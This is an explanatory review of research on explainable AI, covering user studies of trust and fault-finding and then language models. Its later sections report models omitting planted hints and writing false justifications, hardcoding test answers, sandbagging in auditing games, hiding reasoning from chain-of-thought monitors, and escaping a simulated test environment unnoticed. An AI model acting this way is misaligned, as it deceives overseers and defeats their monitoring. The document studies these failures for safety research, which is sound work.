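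The maps contained enough information to identify them even when the image had no artefact and belonged to a class that never appeared with the artefact. But Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would alert a human reader.

The reply overstates how "unknown" these faults were. The classifier was trained on dozens of networks with exactly the same artefact, and nobody could build such a collection without already knowing about the artefact. A stronger test would use a kind of artefact that was absent from the classifier's training. The images were also much simpler than X-rays. Still, the method could be useful for screening. A regulator could train a classifier on networks that depend on hospital tags, then run it on every X-ray model that a company submits.

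### Looking for an AI's mistakes

People can also miss faults in simple models. Adebayo and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues altered the features of a linear model that predicts house prices and tested whether people could identify its mistakes. Participants could see the model's weights but still found it hard to debug. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s had also missed faults in readable models.

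Researchers at Oregon State University, working in the DARPA programme, tried to make faults easier to find. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, asked 65 people to look for flaws in an AI that plays a version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The participants knew this type of game but had never taken a class in AI. For each decision, the explanation showed five moves the AI had evaluated, what it predicted would follow each, and its estimated chance of winning. All this came from the AI's own search, so there was little doubt that the explanation was faithful.

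The explanations contained ten bugs. In one, the AI predicted two new soldiers of the same type, although the only building that could produce them made one at a time. The researchers took the bugs from the AI's real errors and exaggerated those that were too small to notice easily.

Half the participants searched however they liked. The others followed a procedure adapted from US Army debriefings. They wrote down what the AI had just done, why they thought it had done so, and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the explanation before starting the next.

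| | Free search | Structured review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 8% | 23% |
| Share of reports that were real bugs | 12% | 18% |

The structured review helped a good deal, but the second row shows that people still missed more than three quarters of the bugs. They knew the game, had a tutorial of at least half an hour, knew that the AI was going to lose, and had up to 40 minutes for each of two decisions. A doctor on a night shift has none of these advantages. AI specialists might have done better. Everybody saw the same explanations, so the experiment can't show how many bugs people would have found without them.

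An earlier study from the same university did include such a group. In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) had 124 people watch an AI play a simpler game and then write down how they thought it worked. Some saw heat maps, some saw bars showing the rewards that the AI expected, some saw both and some saw neither. Only people who saw both described the AI significantly better than people who saw neither. In every group, success at predicting the AI's next move varied widely from one decision to another and showed no sign of improving with practice. The study measured understanding, which should make faults easier to find, but it did not measure whether people found them.

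The most encouraging result comes from the DARPA-funded study in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. Players in another StarCraft II game defended a base and could hand over some of their soldiers to an AI helper. The researchers had sabotaged the helper so that it failed in about a third of the attacks, for instance whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. After studying explanations of the helper's actions, players better understood when it would fail and used it more at the right times. Some lured enemies out of the bottom left so the helper would keep working.

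To achieve this improvement, an experimenter walked the players through the explanations and had them read each one aloud and reflect on it. Some players rejected correct explanations because they thought no human would fail that way. The paper reports no significant improvement without explanations, but it gives neither the number of players nor the size of the effects. The players had also spent more time with the game by the final test.

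The same paper describes how its researchers found a fault by accident. They had trained an AI to play the arcade game Amidar, and it seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. They tried to explain its moves by working out what it would have done if, for example, an enemy had not been there, but the answers were inconsistent. They spent a long time debugging their explanation software before they suspected the AI. When they removed enemies or moved the player to another part of the board, the AI's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations but had not learned to play the game in general. The inconsistent explanations were the first sign of a problem, but the researchers needed a direct test to tell whether the explanations or the AI were at fault.

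### Satisfaction and trust

Many studies ask people whether an explanation makes them trust a system. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (2025), Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a statistically clear but modest correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% (0.20²) of the variation in trust.

Most of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the correlation doesn't show whether that trust was warranted. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) likewise reports that explanations significantly increased trust in a game-playing AI and acceptance of it. The explanations included how well the AI would play in similar situations, which helps users decide when to rely on it. But a rise in average trust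 is an improvement only if the AI is better than users had assumed.

If people like any explanation, satisfaction ratings can't separate good explanations from empty ones. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested this with chess puzzles. Mechanical Turk workers practised two tactics with moves recommended by a computer. One group got informative explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." A second group got uninformative ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous," which they could have guessed from the recommendation itself. A third group got none. All three then solved test puzzles on their own.

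The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so someone who needed 2 moves and 50 seconds got 0.10. On the test puzzles, the average was 0.129 after informative explanations, 0.102 after uninformative ones and 0.110 after none. Only the difference between informative and uninformative explanations was statistically significant. In the practice round, when the recommendations were still available, the group with uninformative explanations did best, and significantly better than the group with none.

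Satisfaction was about the same in all three groups, which doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that most explanations increase satisfaction, whatever their quality. People who had learned from good explanations rated them no higher than others rated empty ones, so a survey alone would have missed the difference in learning. The test scores also need some caution, because the researchers dropped nearly half of the attempts, including all the unfinished ones. They wrote the explanations by hand, so the study is about how people respond to explanations, not about any method of producing them.

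The wider literature shows the same gap between how people feel and what they can do. In the 97 user studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations tended to make people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on tests of their understanding. About half of the studies of trust found that explanations increased it. Only 15 of the 97 papers measured whether people could detect undesired behaviour, such as a model using a feature it shouldn't.

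### Whether decisions improve

An explanation could help a doctor decide which warnings to ignore even if it doesn't help her find the fault in the network. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments, the largest body of evidence on this question. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI (by 0.23). Whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference. The paper suggests that researchers give less attention to explanations and more to questions such as how to divide a task between people and AI.

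Results vary widely around the averages. In one set of experiments, people working alone recognised 55% of fake hotel reviews, the AI recognised 73%, and the two together recognised 69%. With photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

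This judgement matters because following the network more often does not in itself make a doctor more accurate. Suppose a doctor and a network are each right on 80 of 100 patients. Both are right on 65, only the doctor on 15, only the network on another 15, and neither on 5. If an explanation simply makes the doctor follow the network more often, whether or not it is right, she gains as many correct decisions in one group of 15 as she loses in the other, and she stays at 80. If it helps her side with whichever is right in four out of five of those 30 cases, she reaches 65 + 24 = 89.

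Now suppose the network is right for 90 patients and the doctor for 70. Anything that makes her follow the network more, even an empty explanation, will improve her results. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, points out that in many of the studies with positive results, the AI was more accurate than the people using it, so it is unclear whether the explanations improved understanding or only encouraged blind trust. In studies where people and AI were about equally accurate, explanations did not improve results over predictions alone. People relied more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, the pattern Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have without it.

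The more recent *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found something similar with explanations written by a language model. Participants relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, but much of the increase came from cases where its prediction was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. The people who saw only the prediction were best at telling good advice from bad. The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis, so it needs confirmation.

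Some kinds of explanation help people decide better than others. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews the conflicting results and finds that lists of important features, the most familiar kind of explanation, rarely help a person and an AI working together outperform either one alone. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments, one with tables and one with text, in which non-experts saw highlighted features, similar past cases or no explanation. Only the similar cases improved their overall performance. In the experiment with tables, people who saw highlighted features did worse than people who saw no explanation. A past case has a known outcome, so it gives the reader some evidence about the right answer, whereas a list of features only describes how the model reached its answer.

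*Selective Explanations* (2023) used people's input to choose which parts of an explanation to display. On randomly chosen cases, this led people to rely less on wrong predictions and make better decisions. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a study in which explanations helped people judge whether an AI's stock-price predictions were correct. In another study, on images, implausible explanations made people underestimate the system's accuracy.

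### Learning from outcomes

Most of these experiments never told participants whether they had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, and found that only ten had any condition with such feedback. In a typical experiment, people made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice or feedback, so they had little chance to learn which explanations were signs that the AI might be wrong.

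People and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone when people had explanations but no feedback (−0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). They seemed to do better when people had both (0.30), but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. This suggests that people can learn to use explanations if they find out how each case ended.

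This evidence is only suggestive, because just 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen other characteristics of the studies and the direction of the effect stayed the same, but none of the 74 papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment.

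The hospital could easily give doctors feedback, since the laboratory reports within days whether a patient had an infection. Doctors would then learn which warnings tend to be false, and perhaps which lists of features tend to accompany them, but not that the dependence on culture orders is a fault. Under the hospital's present policy, warnings with "culture ordered" at the top of the list will usually be right, so doctors will learn from the feedback to trust them.

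## Whether the aim carries over to large language models

The infection network returns one number, and within days the laboratory reports whether it was right. Suppose the hospital also has a large language model, a network trained to continue text, which reads each patient's record and writes the discharge letter. Nobody knows how to build a readable model for that job, so anyone who wants to check the model by examining its reasons needs a separate method to explain them. The usual method, which gives a list of scores for parts of the input, works much less well for the language model than for the infection network.

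### A million scores for one letter

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An attribution method would explain each choice separately by scoring every token that came before it. If the model reads a 2,000-token record and writes a 600-token letter, the method would return 600 × 2,000 = 1.2 million scores for the record and about 180,000 for the effect of earlier tokens in the letter on later ones.

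A doctor could instead ask about a single sentence. If the letter states that the patient has no allergies, a method could score each paragraph of the record by how much it raised the probability of that sentence. The scores might lead her to a nurse's note that the model had misread. But they measure the probability of the exact wording. If the model would have written "no known allergies" without the note, the note gets a high score even though it didn't change the meaning.

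The difficulty grows when the model works as an *agent*, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a search program or the hospital's booking system. The result of each step becomes part of the input to the next. If the model books an appointment wrongly, the scores might correctly point to the search result just before the booking, even though the mistake was a choice the model made forty steps earlier.

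The model's intended behaviour is also harder to specify. The infection warning has a right answer for each patient, whereas many different letters would be acceptable, and no list of requirements covers everything that could be wrong with a letter. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended, which is nearly the original promise of explainable AI. The faults AISI wants monitors to catch include plain mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved.

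Some of these faults are tendencies that no single input would reveal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and to behave normally with everyone else. Each compliment might look reasonable on its own, so a reader would have to compare many conversations to see the pattern.

### Planting a hint

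An alternative is to ask the model why it wrote what it did, which produces what Afroogh and colleagues call a *self-explanation*. The model generates this reply in the same way as any other text, so the reasons it gives may fit the answer without having helped produce it. REX, the 1992 expert system that reconstructed its arguments after reaching a conclusion, had the same weakness.

Many recent models also write out a *chain of thought*, step-by-step reasoning before the answer. This is more promising, because the steps become part of the model's input and can affect what it writes next. But the steps may not give the real reasons for the answer. Researchers usually don't know those reasons, so to test this they plant one themselves.

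Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe how the test works. A model answers a multiple-choice question, say with B. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint changed the answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. They ignore questions on which the model doesn't switch.

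Anthropic ran a test of this kind in April 2025. The Brazilian magazine Exame reports in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and left out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models, which mentioned the hint in at most 20% of cases. When the hint was in the question's metadata or was a pattern of black squares next to the right answers, the models almost never mentioned it.

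Zaman and Srivastava nevertheless think the test is too harsh, because a short text can't include everything that influenced an answer, and an incomplete account isn't necessarily a false one. They took chains that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to it. More than 20% of the chains passed this second test in many settings, and 60% did in one. Passing shows that the reasoning affected the answer, but not that it was honest, because a false argument can also affect the answer.

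They also had the models answer each question many times, and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. If c of n chains mention it, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains out of n. For one of the models, the chance of a mention of the professor was close to 90% with 16 chains. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that single chains are incomplete. But even if only one chain in ten mentioned the professor, 16 chains would include a mention about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), and a doctor who checks a letter normally reads one. For the metadata and the black squares, extra chains hardly helped.

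A planted hint is also an unusually simple cause of a model's answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hase and Potts on training models to explain themselves more faithfully. In that work, one method improved results by 35 percentage points in hint tests but by only 2 on a more general set of questions.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful. If an agent writes that it is going to get round a restriction, a person or a second model can stop it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers invest in such monitoring, although it misses some misbehaviour. They also warned that the opportunity to monitor might be fragile, and events since then support the warning.

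One threat is that models may no longer need to write down their reasoning. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested earlier had reached about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing. Since developers want better prediction for other reasons, the problem will probably grow.

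The other threat is that models can increasingly control what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that they could hardly do so. Researchers gave 13 models instructions such as avoiding a certain word while reasoning, and the models succeeded in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases in OpenAI's tests with chains of moderate length, according to Financial Express's *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. These tests measure what models can do when instructed. AISI has no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use, and even recent models struggle to keep up such control over tens of thousands of words.

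The result matters in practice because checking a model's actions can't fully replace checking its reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers commonly have one AI agent review another's actions and reasoning text. In one AISI experiment where the monitor saw only the actions, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards got out of the weakest simulated test environment unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Earlier models got out unnoticed in less than 15% of their attempts.

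A monitor can also miss more violations when it reads the chain of thought. Exame describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in the records of GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has published the number of records or explained the difference, and in other tests the reasoning helped. Plausible reasoning may have misled the monitor, as persuasive explanations sometimes mislead people.

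Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's output. This stage improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less readable in different ways. But a chain can be informative without being faithful. For example, if a model always gives the same false excuse before a bad answer, the excuse predicts the answer very well even though it misstates the model's reasons.

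### Looking inside the network

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out how a network's parts produce its output. Some hoped early on to find a neuron for each concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simplified example of why this failed, in which neurons 1 and 2 together might stand for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread". Combining neurons this way lets the network represent far more concepts than it has neurons, but it makes each neuron hard to interpret on its own.

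A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the outputs a of one layer and calculates

h = max(0, Wa + b) and â = Vh + c

Each number in h is the strength of one *direction*, a particular combination of neurons, and â is an attempt to rebuild a from those strengths. There are usually many more directions than neurons. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

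‖a − â‖² + λ Σ hⱼ

The first part is the error in reconstructing a. The second penalizes every active direction, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few of them.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the autoencoder has directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). When the layer's output is (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder could rebuild it from the first two directions with strengths 0.6 and 0.8, for a penalty of 1.4λ, or from the third alone with strength 1, for a penalty of λ. Training favours the lower penalty. A person or another language model then looks at the texts that activate the third direction most and gives it a label, perhaps "drug allergies". TCAV also represents a concept as a direction, but there the analyst chooses the concept first, whereas with an autoencoder she has to interpret the direction afterwards.

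In *circuit tracing*, researchers replace parts of the network with an approximation made of such directions, then calculate how much each active direction adds to later ones and to the next token. For the discharge letter, a diagram of these contributions might lead from the word "penicillin" in the record, through "drug allergies", to a warning. The diagram is a local explanation of the approximation, so researchers check it by switching off a direction in the real network to see whether the warning disappears.

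Sparse autoencoders have some of the weaknesses of older explanation methods. Astral Codex Ten reports that teams using them to map the same model got different maps, and that a direction labelled "God" could respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection. The maps were generally no better than simpler methods at detecting lies.

*I Can See Everything*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a more hopeful claim by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, that most neurons in modern language models are readable. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in one model have a single main function. That would count against Freiesleben and König's doubts about whether neurons stand for concepts, at least in language models. Mowshowitz considers it good work but doesn't think it will soon solve interpretability. Even if every neuron had a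 clear label, somebody would still have to work out which neurons together caused the error in the letter.

### One field or two

Reviewers disagree on whether this research belongs to explainable AI. Moshkovitz and colleagues include it. In their sample of conference papers, 31% were about concepts, a category that includes work on sparse autoencoders, and 19% were about mechanistic interpretability, compared with 18% for feature attribution and heat maps. Afroogh and colleagues treat it as a separate activity because it aims to understand the model rather than to make a decision understandable to users.

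The separation is partly historical. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how researchers in language processing had studied the insides of language models for years before a second community, with roots in AI safety, formed around the word "mechanistic". The paper distinguishes four uses of the word, of which the strictest requires a claim about causes inside the network and the loosest covers all interpretability research. The newer community publishes at machine-learning conferences, but also on company blogs and internet forums, which a reviewer searching a database of papers may miss.

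The two communities have arrived at similar criticisms. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that it had given up on ambitious reverse-engineering after trying it. The team now works directly on safety problems and measures its progress on test tasks, which is close to what Moshkovitz and colleagues want from explainable AI.

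Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written more hopefully of a "tantalizing possibility" that people could understand the inner workings of AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. Some newer tools turn a network's internal activity directly into readable text. Karvonen and colleagues describe one tool that puts the activity at a chosen token into words and another that answers questions about it.

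### Searching for a planted objective

If explanations of any kind can show that a language model isn't working as intended, investigators should be able to find a fault that someone else has hidden in the model. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes such a test. Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, a second program that scores its answers. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in this scoring and not to reveal that it was doing so. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

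Three of the four teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Teams could use tests of the model's behaviour, internal analysis and the training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. A hospital that buys a language model would, like that team, lack these samples.

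The teams had another advantage, because none of the models they examined was harmless. People who expect a fault look harder, as the blinded study of image models also found, and these teams couldn't raise a false alarm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage. *Sandbagging* means performing below one's real ability in a test. A red team prepared five language models, two that sandbagged and three harmless ones with distracting quirks. A blue team of three or four people had 160 working hours to work out which models sandbagged.

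The team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three harmless ones. Measurements of the networks' internal activity pointed to a sandbagging model but also raised false alarms, and the team found them hard to trust. In a second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could train the models. After training on a single correct example of the task, every sandbagging model showed its full ability. The harmless models sometimes improved too, so the team still got only two of the five right. A test with one team and so few models can't give a reliable error rate, and a red team trying to deceive may create harder cases than ordinary training does.

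Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so they could repeat the search thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of a language model, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always talk to the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the search counted as a success if any was right.

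| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| A helper program that has the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper program that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper program that supplies the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

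The three best tools test the model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. For example, they raised the agent's success rate on a model sceptical of AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. On the models hardest to investigate, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with conversation alone.

Sometimes the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. One of the models faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder correctly picked out directions about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The doctor who sees "temperature readings" at the top of a list has much the same problem, because she has a true description of the model but doesn't know she should be suspicious.

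### Faults that nobody planted

Behaviour that researchers add through brief extra training may leave clearer traces inside a network than a fault that develops by accident. Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked for odd behaviour in models that nobody had tampered with. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program with a function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9.

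Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. An AI investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" were causing the error and changed them to "a" and "b", after which Gemma misstated the range in 1 of 30. This is a counterfactual explanation confirmed by experiment. It also identifies a shortcut, because Gemma was relying on names that suggest a range instead of following the arithmetic.

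Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to test three tools that read a network's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. A second AI system saw a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and predicted whether the change would alter the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over those it made from the conversation alone. The same kinds of tools had helped in searches for planted behaviour, so success in those searches may be weak evidence that a tool can find natural faults. Most of one tool's descriptions mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but they linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

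The experiment doesn't rule out other uses, such as monitoring an agent for plans to do something forbidden, which requires no predictions about edited prompts. But changing the prompt and running the model again was a more reliable way to find out why a model gave a particular answer, and it cost only one or two dollars per behaviour. Investigators look into an answer only if it seems odd, however, so a discharge letter that reads well but leaves out an allergy could pass without anyone running the experiment.
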